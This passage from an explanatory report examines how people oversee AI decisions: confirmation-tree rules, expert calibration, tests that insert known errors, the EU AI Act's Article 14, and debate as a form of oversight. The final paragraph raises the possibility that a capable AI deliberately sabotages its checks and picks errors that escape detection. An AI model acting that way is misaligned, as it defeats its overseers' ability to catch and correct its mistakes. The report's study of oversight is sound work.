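3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

At least one person therefore supports every final decision. If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability m, and their errors are unrelated, the rule's accuracy is:

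accuracy = h × m + h × (1−m) × h + (1−h) × m × h

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two terms cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with the one who is right. The average number of people needed is 1 plus the probability that the first person and the AI disagree.

The table shows the results when each person is right 80% of the time. For comparison, a majority vote of three people would be right 89.6% of the time. It would need 2.32 people on average, because the third votes only if the first two disagree.

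| AI's accuracy | Accuracy of the confirmation tree | People needed per case |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 1.32 |
| 90% | 92.8% | 1.26 |
| 95% | 94.4% | 1.23 |

The tree does better than both the AI alone and three people when the AI is 90% accurate, but slightly worse than the AI alone when the AI is 95% accurate, because the second person too often sides with a mistaken colleague. The tree always needs more human work than a single reader does, so it saves labour only where an organisation already uses several people per case.

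Berger and colleagues applied the tree to existing answers from six datasets: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasting, one on fake videos and one on whether defendants would be arrested again. The tree was between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. However, it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six. People and AI shared more errors than the formula assumes, which left fewer for the tree to correct.

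Nobody in these datasets was using the tree. The second person had judged the case alone, whereas a real tiebreaker would know that a colleague and an AI disagreed, and might guess which answer was the AI's.

The rule can favour one kind of error over another. A cancer clinic that fears missed tumours could have the AI answer "cancer" whenever it estimates the probability of cancer at more than 10%. Two people would then have to disagree with the AI to clear a patient it had flagged.

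The tree also discards information, because it treats a 51% probability and a 99% probability as the same answer. An organisation that needs a probability could instead combine the person's and the AI's log-odds, with weights fitted to past cases. If the two tend to rely on the same evidence, the fitted weights will be smaller, so the formula corrects for double counting, which doctors failed to do themselves.

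### Recording the expert's probability first

In a third arrangement, experts see the AI's output only after they record their own probability. In trials, this order reduced the AI's influence in some cases, but some experts then stuck to wrong first answers.

Asking experts for a probability before they see the AI's, and again afterwards, gives the organisation a record of all three numbers, even if the order makes no difference to accuracy. Once it knows the outcomes, the organisation can check whether experts' revisions improved their estimates, and whether a formula combining the first two numbers would have done better than the experts' final answers. If the formula would have done better, the organisation could use it by default and ask experts to give a reason for departing from it.

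The main drawback is time, because experts have to judge every case fully before they get any help. They may also enter a careless first number if they know they will see the AI's answer afterwards. An organisation could discourage this by withholding the AI's answer on a few randomly chosen cases, so that the expert's first number is sometimes final.

### The case for keeping experts assisted

If the law or the public requires a person to make the decision, the relevant comparison is between people with AI and people alone. On average, people decide better with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation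 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

AI agents selected these papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The papers also cover many kinds of tasks, so the averages are weak evidence about probability judgments. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This fits the argument for separate roles, but those studies may have differed in other ways.

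Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain in theory when assistance should help. It helps if the new information in the AI's advice is worth more than the harm people do by misusing it. In their model, people treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, and the result depends on how much of it overlaps:

- With little overlap, AI assistance always helps.
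- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people worse, so it is better to withhold its advice until it improves.
- With a lot of overlap, assisted people are never the best option, and the choice is between a person alone and the AI alone.

In all three situations, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. Training people could delay that point. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, a hospital should assign them many more cases with AI assistance once a missed diagnosis costs over $100.

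It is unclear whether training can stop experts from counting evidence twice when the AI has already used it. Danish physicians still did so after being told which evidence the AI had used, so an explanation alone is probably not enough. Practice cases with feedback might work better, particularly if they include some where the AI's answer adds nothing new.

Changing what the AI displays may be easier than changing how people reason. Jain and colleagues showed groups of about 70 people different parts of their fact-checking AI's output. When the AI's verdict on a low-confidence sentence was right, people who saw only its search results and website quotations were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for people without help. When its verdict was wrong, they did about as well as people without help (64% versus 62%).

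People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the verdict was correct. But they did worse than people without help when it was wrong, so they showed no detectable improvement overall. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that a persuasive explanation might lead raters to defer to an AI every time, which could cancel the benefit of involving them.

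Overall accuracy rose from 89.3% when people worked without help to 91.3% when people who saw only the evidence decided the low-confidence sentences. Some of this gain may be due to practice, because the assisted ratings came later and many of the raters could have taken part before.

### Choosing overseers

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2026) found that how much people gain from AI depends on their calibration as well as their accuracy. They asked Prolific participants for the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, with and without AI. Less accurate participants gained more from the AI. Among equally accurate participants, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more.

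In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) looked for the same pattern in the 227 radiologists from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Martin, who also worked on the original study, converted their probabilities for 15 findings into yes/no answers. The radiologists' average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it.

Among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 percentage points more from AI. That difference is small, but it is almost as large as the average gain. Radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate than others with similar calibration gained 0.69 points less.

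The link with calibration is uncertain. It could easily be due to chance in a subsample of 140 radiologists, and also when Martin measured calibration in more detail. The main measure compares only average confidence with average accuracy, so it misses overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel each other out. The study also doesn't show that improving radiologists' calibration would help them use AI.

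A hospital should choose the overseers whose involvement makes the final decisions most accurate, and it can identify them only by measuring that accuracy. It shouldn't choose them only by how much their own accuracy improves when they use the AI, because a weak radiologist who copies a good AI improves a lot but catches none of its errors.

### What an organisation can measure

The first thing to measure is experts' calibration with and without AI. An organisation can compare the two by recording each expert's probability before and after they see the AI's answer, along with the outcome.

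Second, an organisation can insert known AI errors into the work and see how many its overseers catch, as long as it corrects the errors before anyone acts on them. It should include correct answers too. Suppose two overseers each review 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. One rejects 60 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, while the other rejects 60 of each. Both catch the same number of errors, but the second can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

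The inserted errors should resemble those the real AI makes, because experts notice large errors more easily than small ones. They should also be rare enough that overseers don't come to distrust a good system. With so few errors, it is hard to assess individuals. If someone catches 14 of 20 inserted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%, so it may be better to pool results across a team.

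Third, experts can regularly judge some cases without AI, to reveal any loss of skill. Jain and colleagues did this with their raters for a different reason. Unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, when the pool of raters had more practice. By then, showing them the AI's evidence no longer helped, and showing its full output, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. An organisation that had tested its assistant only at the start would have kept using a display that now reduced accuracy.

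All of these measurements require correct answers that don't come from the AI. When there is no clear outcome, organisations often ask people for the answers, and those people may have AI help. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. In the study, 410 online workers labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions, some with labels suggested by a language model.

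Workers who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them, and generally reported more confidence in their answers but did not work faster. The model appeared more accurate when the researchers scored it against these workers' labels than against labels from unaided workers. The task was subjective, so some suggestions may have been improvements. But an organisation that evaluates an AI against answers the AI has influenced will tend to overrate the AI, and then the people who agree with it.

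### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers must enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on an AI's output, a tendency the law calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard it and stop the system.

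These rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the law, such as education and criminal justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

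The AI Act's requirement on awareness of automation bias is modest. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the duty to enable this awareness falls on the company that supplies the AI, although the bias also depends on how the organisation using the system arranges the work. That organisation must assign oversight to competent people, but Article 14 does not require it to make them aware of the bias. A breach would also be hard to prove, according to Laux and Ruschemeier, because often nobody knows what the right decision would have been. Tests with known errors would provide some of the missing evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias.

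Automation bias is the only psychological bias the law mentions. It does not mention giving an AI too little weight or counting shared evidence twice. Warning people only about automation bias could make them more likely to give the AI too little weight.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although countries can exempt police, border and asylum authorities. Separate checks are most useful if the second person doesn't know the first one's answer. But both people may see the AI's proposed match and so make the same mistake.

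### When the AI is better than its overseer

Human checks become harder to justify on accuracy alone as the AI improves. Suppose the AI in the opening example gets 10 of 1,000 questions wrong, while doctors are still wrong 20% of the time. A doctor working independently would disagree with the AI on 206 questions, and the AI would be wrong on 8 of them. If a second doctor settled these disagreements, the two doctors would correct about 6 of the AI's errors and introduce about 40 new ones.

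Dividing the cases between people and AI still works if people are better on some of them and the organisation can tell which. Jain and colleagues could identify such cases because their AI was less accurate than people when its confidence was low. If a future AI is better than people even on the cases that are hardest for it, there will be no cases left to assign to people under this method.

Researchers are therefore testing whether AI can help people judge questions beyond their expertise. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate in experiments with a total of 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Participants chose which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true and rated their confidence, then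 read an exchange between AI systems and answered again.

Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, but guessing would give 50%, so about half of the improvement only brought people up to the level of guessing. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Judging from the percentages, there were about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the single-AI group, so the gap in their final accuracy could easily be due to chance. In the fact-checking experiments, showing raters two opposing AI arguments had no detectable effect.

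Replacing the human overseer with a weaker AI is also unreliable. In the same study, debate made one AI judge more accurate but helped most others little. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research that compared four tests of oversight. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four tests as the overseen system became stronger.

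There are reasons besides accuracy to keep people involved. Jain and colleagues argue that people should continue to judge whether AI systems act in line with human values, and that a capable AI might deliberately sabotage the checks on it. Most experiments on AI advice involve ordinary mistakes or errors that researchers inserted at random, so they provide little evidence about whether an overseer would notice an AI that chose its errors to escape detection.
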